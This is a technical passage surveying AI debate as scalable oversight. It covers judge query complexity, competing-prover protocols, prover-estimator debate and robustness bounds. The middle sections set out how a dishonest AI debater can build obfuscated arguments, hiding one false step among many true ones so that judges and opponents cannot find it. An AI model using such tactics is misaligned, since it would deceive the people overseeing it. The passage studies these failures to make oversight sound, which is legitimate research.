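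For example, suppose the question is whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit can compute the answer with 999,999 gates that each output 1 when their two inputs differ. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate to check and 3 more for that gate's inputs and output, or 23 bits in all.

No protocol could do much better. The judge's first reading is always at the same place, the second is at one of two places, depending on the first bit, and the third is at one of four. Across all possible debates, a judge who makes ℓ readings can therefore reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2<sup>ℓ−1</sup> = 2<sup>ℓ</sup> − 1 different places. If the judge could never reach some input bit, two inputs that differed only in that bit would produce the same game, with the same winner. So if *f* depends on all *n* of its input bits, ℓ must be greater than log *n*, which means at least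 20 readings for the million-bit file. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that a judge who can choose places at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log *n* − 3 readings, or 17 for this file.

The debaters can also settle the dispute by working down the circuit from the final gate. If Alice says that an AND gate gives 0, she names an input that is 0, and if Bob says that an OR gate gives 1, he names an input that is 1. They continue until they reach an input bit. The judge follows their path and reads at most one more bit than the circuit's depth. This resembles the path through an argument tree, and it works well for shallow circuits. But a circuit with *n*<sup>2</sup> gates could be *n* gates deep. If *n* is a thousand, the judge would read about a thousand bits on the way down, compared with only 23 in a single-step challenge.

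The paper's main theorem is that a judge can settle a problem by reading O(log *n*) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length.

One half of the proof applies the single-step challenge to the judge. The 2018 theorem shows that a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. The debaters hold that debate, and then Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken. Bob names a step that is wrong, and the new judge checks only that one. If the old judge's circuit had *n*<sup>3</sup> gates, the new judge reads 3 log *n* + 3 bits. Repeating this with the new judge gains nothing, because writing out that judge's work would take about as many gates as there are places it might read.

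For the other half, suppose the judge reads at most *a* log *n* bits. By the counting argument above, there are fewer than *n*<sup>*a*</sup> places the judge could ever read. The debaters can skip every round outside these places, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice is a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next after each possible series of readings.

The result also shows how hard it would be to find an easily computed function that requires the judge to read noticeably more than the minimum. If someone proved that a function in NP had a DQC of at least log *n* + 6, the upper bound would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8*n* gates. The paper gives about 5*n* as the best known lower bound, and researchers have tried to improve such bounds for decades.

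### Other work on competing provers

Computer scientists studied competing provers long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kol and Raz (2014) recount in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* that Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced games in which a referee exchanges private messages with two all-powerful provers. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that one round of such messages is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds are enough for EXP, the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied the idea to cloud computing in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), where a customer pays several servers to run a program and gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. Their main protocol takes logarithmically many rounds, and they built a working version, called Quin, for Windows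 programs. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (September 2026), Gezer studied a judge whose memory has a fixed size however long the input is. Such a judge can't remember the number of a gate in a large circuit, so one debater reports what several reading heads see as they move over the input, and the judge secretly follows one head. If the judge misses a lie, the other debater concedes the round and the simulation starts again, so the liar has to escape detection every time. For any problem in P, a fixed number of rounds and coin tosses can make the chance of error as small as desired. The judge needs little memory but still has to go through the debate from the beginning.

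A second debater matters most when one wrong answer can change the result. Suppose a procedure returns yes only if a thousand people would all say yes. A single AI system could change the result by giving one false answer, and without a second debater, the judge would have to ask nearly all thousand people to be safe. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) nevertheless want to do without a second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*, because they doubt that one of two AI systems will always be truthful and as able as the other. One of their methods works for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. A false result then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be false, so random checks will probably find a false one.

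Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this more efficient by returning the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that its answers cannot depend on what else the judge has asked. Barnes and her colleagues used saved copies for the same reason. In an experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the judge asked the classifier a median of about 76 questions, while computing the largest result directly would have taken 67 million questions. A deterministic debate needs only one question, but the judge in this experiment didn't have to trust anyone.

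### What the judge's small share leaves out

Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 only tell the judge where to look. The judge checks the other three against the rule for a gate, which takes no expertise. One query can be much harder when the disputed step is a question for a person. For example, "Does this trial have a clear methodological flaw?" counts as one query, but answering it might require reading the entire trial and knowing a good deal about statistics. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how questions about human values would change its count.

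Asking only one question also means that its answer decides the debate. The model in which people's answers vary allows for disagreement between them, but not for a mistake that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a problem for future work, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. Alice can do this more easily when she chooses the plan herself, because she can look for a false argument whose only bad step is one that people tend to accept.

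The definition of DQC doesn't limit how much the debaters write. In the million-gate example, Alice writes 999,999 bits, though the judge doesn't have to read them all. She must commit to every bit before Bob names a gate, or she could change the values around it. A computer can easily store a million bits, but a record of a long argument in ordinary language would take more computation to produce, because an AI system has to generate every line.

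Most of the work can fall to the debaters. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human checks on an argument tree to one, but the debaters would still need time proportional to the number of leaves. A million leaves may be manageable, but a tree with ten subclaims per claim and twenty levels has 10<sup>20</sup>, too many for any debater to write out or check. Bob might then be sure that Alice's answer is wrong but be unable to name a bad step, so the judge would have nothing to check.

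## Flaws that neither debater can locate

Bob can get stuck in this way even when Alice's argument is short enough to write out. It happened in the physics debates, after cross-examination and the other new rules had dealt with evasion and shifting meanings. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but:

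- One bad step, or a few, is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that a search along random branches would probably miss the bad ones.
- Neither debater knows where the bad steps are.

Bob may have an excellent argument of his own for the right answer, but when Alice asks which of her steps he rejects, he can honestly say only that each has a small chance of being wrong.

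Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create it with ordinary-language arguments that looked much like honest ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the problem as the main way debate could fail to reproduce the answers of the longer procedure it is meant to speed up.

### What the judge sees

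Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true, but her argument has a thousand steps and an error in any of them would invalidate it. A dishonest Bob says that there must be an error somewhere, but that he can't find it. The judge hears the same exchange as in the obfuscated case, in which Alice says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument and Bob says it is too high.

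Checking one step hardly helps the judge. In the honest argument the step will be correct, and in an obfuscated argument with one flaw it will be correct 999 times out of 1,000. A judge who started at 50% confidence that Alice was honest would rise to only about 50.03% after finding the step correct.

If the honest Alice could convince the judge that Bob would have found any flaw in her argument, his failure to name one would count in her favour. But Bob might have missed a flaw. Even if he wouldn't have, Alice may not know that, or may know it only from long experience that she can't turn into an argument the judge can follow.

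### One false leaf among 2<sup>*d*</sup>

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for hiding a single false statement among as many true ones as Alice likes. Alice has to defend a false statement *F*. To make the probabilities exact, suppose there are three coins under three cups, and neither debater can look. *A*, *B* and *C* are the statements that the first, second and third coins show heads. Alice supports *F* with two claims:

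- (1) *A*
- (2) *A* ⇒ *F*

The arrow means logical implication, which is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Since *F* is false, (2) is false exactly when *A* is true. So one of the two claims is false whichever way the coin landed, and Bob can only guess which.

Alice now supports (1) with two claims about the second coin:

- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

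She supports (2) with two claims about the third:

- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Each pair yields the claim above it by modus ponens. The table covers every way the coins could have landed.

| Coins | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* true, *C* true | True | True | **False** | True |
| *A* true, *C* false | True | True | True | **False** |
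| *A* false, *B* true | **False** | True | True | True |
| *A* false, *B* false | True | **False** | True | True |

When *A* is true, (1.1) and (1.2) are true whatever *B* is, because both have a true right side. When *A* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are true whatever *C* is. Each row has a probability of one quarter, so each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The same step works on any claim *X*. Alice flips a new coin, lets *Y* be the claim that it shows heads, and replaces *X* with *Y* ⇒ *X* and (*Y* ⇒ *X*) ⇒ *X*. If *X* is true, both replacements are true. If *X* is false, exactly one replacement is false: the first if the coin shows heads, the second if it shows tails. Splitting a false claim for *d* rounds therefore produces 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds give 1,024 leaves, and twenty give more than a million.

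Alice's use of *B* ⇒ *A* instead of *B* matters. If she had supported *A* with both *B* and *B* ⇒ *A*, she might have added a false *B* beneath a true *A*, giving Bob a second false statement to find. She also benefits from not knowing how the coins landed. Bob can question a saved copy of her as often as he likes, but the copy doesn't know where the false leaf is either.

Separating facts from inferences doesn't help Bob. The first split produces one factual claim, *A*, and one implication. After the second split, all four leaves are implications, so the judge has no factual claims to separate out. The false leaf is always an implication, even when the original error was a false factual claim. Checking the form of the argument doesn't help either, because every use of modus ponens is valid. Lean would accept the derivation of *F* and list the four leaves as axioms.

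In ordinary language, though, nobody would accept "if the second coin shows heads, so does the first" as a reasonable inference. People expect the "if" part of such a sentence to be a reason for believing the rest. To fool a judge, Alice needs subclaims that seem relevant.

### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

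Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number *X* for which a factor seems about as likely to lie below as above, then claims that there is no prime factor less than *X* and none greater than *X*. At least one of these claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored RSA-2048. Alice can keep dividing the range into smaller intervals, and at most two of them will contain a factor, however many she makes.

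Bob's own argument is that a standard test shows the number isn't prime. He supports the test with a lemma and a proof that, given the lemma, the test is always right when it reports that a number isn't prime. Alice can reply, as he did, that one of these parts must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would really defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring the number. Barnes told Filan that the proof isn't even very long. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is sound, while Bob's failure to find a factor would mean very little. Such evidence is limited, however, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments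 that depend on a problem like factoring.

### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, using a looser version of the logical recipe:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
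2. Make sure that it would really help your case if it were true, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Do the same for the claims you now have to defend.

*B* ⇒ *A* fits this description because it is certain to be true if *A* is true and has an even chance of being true if *A* is false. After many rounds, Alice is either defending something true or has so many substantial falsehoods to build on that she can easily argue for her answer.

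The researchers published example debates about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the argument contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every statement. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example gave the probabilities expected from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

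For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also published parts of honest arguments. One argument tree had about 30 statements with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement at its leaves was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. If 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%, so a dishonest debater can cast serious doubt on the whole argument by doubting every step a little.

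Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf statement a 99.9% probability of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater scores about 0.06 more than the dishonest one if the statement is true, but about 5.3 less if it is false, so the judge would have to be about 99% sure of the statement before the honest debater had the better expected score. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a person.

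Another honest tree had more than 20 statements, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one statement, because its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To repair the argument, the debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg.

These examples show that the problem is plausible, but they don't measure how often it occurs. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated it in experiments. They had written and looked over a number of such arguments, and concluded that people could get good at this with practice. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

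### When the debaters know more than they can write out

An honest expert often can't give a short argument for an answer because they didn't reach it through one. Experts rely on concepts and instincts built up over years, and they have to do without these shortcuts when convincing a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many questions, but that they could write out a case for that confidence, in steps a layperson can check, for far fewer of them.

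AI systems may have the same difficulty. Barnes gives the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and let its opponent dispute one of these figures, as in the debate about counting primes. But an efficient model keeps the rule and discards the record of how the rule did on each piece of data, so neither debater could say which figure was wrong.

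*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds this to the mathematical model with a second oracle, *D*, which represents what the debaters know, alongside the human-judgment oracle *H*. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". *D* can answer everything that *H* can and more, and any question to *D* can be broken into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

Suppose Alice's procedure consists of 1,000 questions to *D*, and justifying each answer to a person takes 1,000 steps. Writing out every justification would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes down her 1,000 answers, Bob disputes one, and she writes out the 1,000 steps behind that answer. This takes 2,000 steps, and the reduction grows quickly with more levels of recursion.

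But Alice can choose a procedure in which *D* can't answer any of the questions. She answers yes or no anyway, and exactly one of her answers is wrong. *D* returns "I don't know" every time, so Bob has to work through all 1,000 answers in full, which again takes a million steps.

### What random checking can establish

Barnes and Christiano's limit for debaters with polynomial time was MA, the randomised relative of NP. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), which studies whether a judge can verify an AI system's output without learning the confidential data behind it, helps explain why. One of its proofs merges the honest opponent and the judge into a single verifier, which runs both internally and exchanges messages with Alice, the other debater. The debate's guarantees carry over to this two-party conversation.

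If the honest Alice also runs in polynomial time, the verifier can simulate her too, given a short hint containing the information she uses, such as the results of her training. Some hint lets the simulated Alice win if the claim is true, but none does if it is false, because the honest Bob can then beat any Alice. The hint is therefore a certificate that the verifier can check in polynomial time using random numbers, as in the definition of MA.

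Debate can still save human effort under this limit. The merged verifier has to make all of Bob's predictions about human answers, while in a real debate Bob makes them and a person may have to answer only one question. But the debaters can't establish anything that would take far more computation to check than they have.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, in practice, judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find its flaws. The argument must be small, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. A judge would have to check 922 of 1,024 leaves to have a 90% chance of finding a single false one. If at least a tenth of the leaves had to be false for the conclusion to fail, 22 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

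Li and colleagues have since proved that better rules can't remove this obstacle if human judgment is a black box and every subclaim must be true. In their proof, a checker has the full argument tree and help from an honest Bob. If the two together ask *m* questions about 1,024 true leaves, at least one leaf has a probability of at most *m*/1,024 of being examined. Making that leaf false reverses the correct verdict, but the checker will behave as before unless it or Bob examines that leaf. To be right 90% of the time, the checker needs at least 820 questions, including any that Bob answers for himself.

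This proof assumes that debaters can learn about a leaf only by asking about it. But mathematicians reading a proof can often tell where a mistake is likely to be, so Bob's argument about RSA-2048 is easier to trust than its length alone would suggest. It is hard, though, to convince a judge that the debaters have this kind of insight into a particular argument.

### Writing everything out, and other remedies

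One reader of the 2020 report suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, in language the judge can understand. The honest debater could then quote a contradiction or an unsupported statement from the other side's text. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, which would limit debate to problems in the complexity class MA.

Doubly-efficient debate has the same requirement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A human-readable version of an AI's reasoning may be too long to write out. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and on a common assumption in computer science, one can imitate the other with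 only a polynomial slowdown, but that could still mean *n*<sup>100</sup> steps. Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power to write out and check everything, a model trained to imitate human judges could go through every step without any debate.

Another reader proposed letting Bob start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. But Bob may have only a feeling that it is. Someone who has solved many physics problems, for example, may sense that Alice's approach makes the question messier than necessary, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges wouldn't know either, and a dishonest debater could make the same accusation against an honest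 argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way for Bob to back up such an accusation. He makes up a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice. With RSA-2048, he would multiply two large primes and ask the copy about the factors of the product. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can expose the error. If it can't answer, this suggests Alice couldn't have known the answers in her original argument.

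This works only if Bob can produce such problems and Alice can't tell them from real ones. Some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a hard-to-reverse way, don't meet the first condition, because making a puzzle along with its solution is very hard. A reader asked what would happen if the copy always said "I don't know". The answer was that Bob would have to show that his problem was about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to define this usefully.

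Judges could instead refuse to accept certain kinds of argument. Banning arguments that rely on factoring would deal with RSA-2048, but the physics arguments have no such identifying feature. They are long and a single error can ruin them, which is also true of many honest arguments. A judge who rejected all such arguments would be safe from obfuscation but would also reject some true answers, sacrificing completeness for soundness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this trade-off, so an honest debater has to find an argument for the same answer that can survive small errors.

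## Arguments that tolerate some false subclaims

Small errors do little harm to some arguments and ruin others. The difference depends on how many of its premises the conclusion needs.

### How doubt adds up

The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of reasoning around the rule that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Patrick Suppes first proved this in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). This holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

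If an argument has 60 premises, each 99% likely to be true, the uncertainties add up to 60%. The conclusion is therefore at least 40% likely, and nobody can guarantee more without further information. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 55%. If they are always true or false together, it is 99%. If no two are ever false at once, it is only 40%, because the chance that some premise is false is then the full 60%.

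An obfuscated argument is the extreme form of this worst case. In the coin example, ten rounds of splitting gave 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which was false. Each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true, but the leaves' chances of being false add up to exactly 100%, and the conclusion is certainly false.

Adams and Levine showed in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that nobody can improve the bound for arguments that need every premise. With 100 essential premises at 99% each, the conclusion may have zero probability. An argument with that many premises therefore needs redundancy, so that its conclusion still follows if some of them are false.

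One example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. Each answer is reliable enough to accept by itself, but it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats. "At least 600" is much safer, because it is still true if 29 of those 629 answers are wrong.

Now suppose the conclusion about the 60 premises holds as long as more than half of them are true, so it fails only if at least 30 are false. The average number of false premises is 0.6, so 30 or more can be false at most 0.6/30, or 2%, of the time.

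| 60 premises at 99% each | Worst case | Independent premises |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion needs all of them | 40% | 55% |
| Conclusion needs more than half | 98% | Almost 100% |

If each of *n* premises has uncertainty ε and the conclusion is that more than *a* of them are true, Adams and Levine give the conclusion's greatest possible uncertainty as ε/(1 − *a*/*n*), capped at 100%.

They also warn that independence is an assumption about the world and can't be inferred from an argument's form. If a conclusion needs at least two of three premises to be true and each premise has an uncertainty of 10%, the conclusion's uncertainty is 2.8% if the premises are independent but could reach 15% if they aren't. The assumption is especially risky in a debate, because a dishonest debater chooses the premises.

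### Betting against Bob's probabilities

In the debates described so far, Bob had to choose which subclaim to attack. In *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, Alice makes that choice. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is. Alice, the prover, then has to find a probability that is wrong. The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from July 2026, has these rules:

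1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also lists subclaims that settle the claim.
3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This also gives a probability for each subclaim by itself.
4. A random draw selects one combination according to Bob's figures, and the aggregator computes whether the claim would be true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she scores this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse.
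5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. At a leaf, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. On average, Alice gains in step 4 only if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims disagree with his earlier probability for the claim in the direction she predicted. She also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

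Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. The claim needs all of them, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have found the false one only one time in ten. Under the new rules, he gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and says that exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities are consistent because the claim is false in every case he considers possible. Alice then has to bet on a subclaim. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero, so she could gain only if she knew something about where the flaw was.

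Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code in which a programmer has put all of a task's logic into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer can find them. Under the new rules, the reviewer can give the function a low probability of working. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to show that the code is probably right, even if some of the tests prove little.

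### Why honest arguments need stability

The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and needs all 100 of its subclaims, which are also true. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99%, and says that exactly one subclaim is false. His figures are again consistent, but his error of 100 percentage points on the claim shrinks to one point on each subclaim. If Alice splits one of these into another hundred, Bob can reduce his error to a hundredth of a point, so she can win almost nothing when a person judges a leaf.

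Bob can't do this if the claim only requires more than half of the subclaims to be true. To keep the claim false in every combination, he has to make at least 50 of the 100 subclaims false each time. He must then assign a probability of 50% or less to at least one subclaim that is actually true, which gives Alice a large error to expose.

A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if the aggregator's verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors depend on each other. In the two examples, ρ is 100 when the claim needs every subclaim and 2 when it needs more than half. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest Alice gains more by catching Bob than she lost earlier.

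The original preprint defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, which caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

The corrected theorem has two parts, for a tree *d* levels deep:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and all her decompositions are ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does.
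- **Soundness:** whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average to *c*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η smaller by using more computation.

With three levels and a ρ of 2, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625. If she lies on one question in five, she earns at most 0.05 plus η. With a ρ of 10, the two figures are 0.0001 and 0.00008, and the difference would be hard to detect during training.

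Only the completeness part requires stability. Bob's reply also works against unstable arguments, so Alice can't benefit from using one to defend a lie. But if she knows the right answer and has only unstable arguments for it, Bob may still beat her. The method is then less useful because it fails to establish some true answers.

The soundness proof constructs Bob's reply by a series of corrections. Bob starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a test that can tell his probabilities from the truth, he adjusts them to weaken the test, repeating this until no such test is left. The proof limits the number of corrections, but nobody can carry them out because each one requires knowing the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but finding him is left to training.

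Bob's computation also grows in proportion to 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims, because he must consider every combination. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. It limits how much redundancy Alice can put into one step, so she can't just list a hundred studies.

The theorem assumes that Bob can use the same abilities as Alice. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that Alice shouldn't be able to hide the flaw if the two are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning or context, but that this doesn't hold if Alice is a much stronger model. Another reader asked about systematic human bias, such as a tendency to find cheerful statements more believable. Irving agreed that this could make the answers wrong even if the debate worked as intended.

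### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues later gave Bob a simpler task. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. She loses if the aggregator doesn't produce her answer from these labels. Bob then calculates how sensitive the verdict is to wrong labels. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. At a leaf, a person decides whether Alice's label is right.

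Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are flawed, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding one she is wrong about.

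If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong label is enough to reverse the verdict. Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with one random check, so he would have to check almost all 50 to be confident. With an agreed limit of 4 wrong labels, Alice loses for offering such a fragile argument.

The limit applies to a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose labels, if all reversed together, would change the verdict. To find the sensitivity, assign each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

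ρ = min Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, her wrong labels form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the verdict. The weights *t*<sub>*i*</sub> in this block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of the wrong labels with probability at least 1/ρ.

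| Aggregator | Alice's labels | ρ | Bob's chance of finding a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 99 | All true | 99/50, about 2 | At least 51% |
| More than half of 99 | 66 true | 66/17, about 3.9 | At least 26% |
| More than half of 99 | 50 true | 50 | At least 2% |
| All of 99 | All true | 99 | At least 1% |
| The first of three, and either of the others | All true | 2 | At least 50% |

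In the second row, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17. In the fourth row, every subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1. In the last row, the first subclaim has a weight of 1 and the other two can have ½ each, so Bob picks the first subclaim half the time.

This ρ is the same number as in the definition of stability. Adams and Levine had in effect calculated it for arguments whose premises are all supposed to be true. The greatest possible uncertainty of the conclusion is ρ times the uncertainty of each premise, capped at 100%.

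In the table, the aggregator is assumed to be correct. If Alice also had to defend an implication statement, as in Harth's model, that statement would need a weight of 1, because the whole argument depends on it. This would raise ρ from about 3.9 to 4.9 in the second row and from 99 to 100 in the fourth, so letting Bob dispute the inference adds little to the work either argument requires.

### The cost of a deep tree

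If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from one false label to another at each level. In a tree *d* levels deep, he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, so the judge has to repeat the debate on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times.

A tree with 99 subclaims per claim and three levels has 970,299 leaves. If ρ is at most 4 at every step, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 147 debates catch it with a probability of at least 90%. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so the judge has to make 147. But if every claim needs all its subclaims, ρ is 99 and the judge would need more than two million debates for the same probability, which is more work than reading every leaf.

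This protocol makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning that honest play works whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable tree wins every debate, and an honest Bob catches a dishonest Alice's lies at the stated rate without knowing her strategy. Prover-estimator debate gives a weaker guarantee, a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. It also limits Alice's lies only on average over many questions, while the newer protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

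The limit they proved for arguments that need every subclaim is a special case of a more general one. If human judgment is a black box and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions about the leaves, even with help from an honest Bob. When ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, that is 52 questions, so no protocol can do much better than theirs. The earlier figure of 820 questions for 1,024 leaves comes from setting ρ to 2 and *d* to 10.

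A protocol could get past this limit only by using information about how people judge, beyond the answers they give. Some famous results in complexity theory depend on looking inside a computation in this way. Here, that would mean reading the code of human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

### Doing without an opponent

If Bob mainly picks subclaims at random, the judge might not need him. This is why the random checks of Chen and colleagues work for what they call ε-robust procedures, which can tolerate a small fraction ε of wrong answers.

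In the most efficient version, Alice records every question and answer and sends the judge a short code computed from the record, which makes it infeasible for her to change the record later. She then proves cryptographically that running the procedure with these answers produces her result. Finally, the judge picks some entries at random and asks people those questions. If ε is 1%, 230 random checks have about a 90% chance of exposing a false result, however long the record is.

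This method separates inferences from facts completely. A cryptographic proof verifies that the result follows from the recorded answers, and people check only the answers. The proof is secure only against an AI system with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have a version that works against a system with unlimited computing power, but it takes many more rounds, and more human questions if later questions depend on earlier answers.

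In another setting, where the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, they need only one query. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so a single random check almost certainly exposes a false record. Databases can be put into this form, but there is no reason to think that human judgment can.

Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional human mistakes, but an argument that depends on every answer is still not robust against Alice. Suppose a result requires yes to all of 1,000 questions. Alice can overturn it by changing one answer, or 0.1% of the record. If eleven people answer each question, she has to change six answers out of 11,000, or about 0.05%. To be robust, the argument needs redundant evidence for its conclusion, so that no single question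 decides it.

Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness implies low fractional block sensitivity. Their protocol can also give more weight to the most important subclaims, and Alice can build her argument as the debate goes on. The method without an opponent needs a complete procedure from the start, so it can't yet verify work that nobody knows how to specify.

### Training a prover and an estimator

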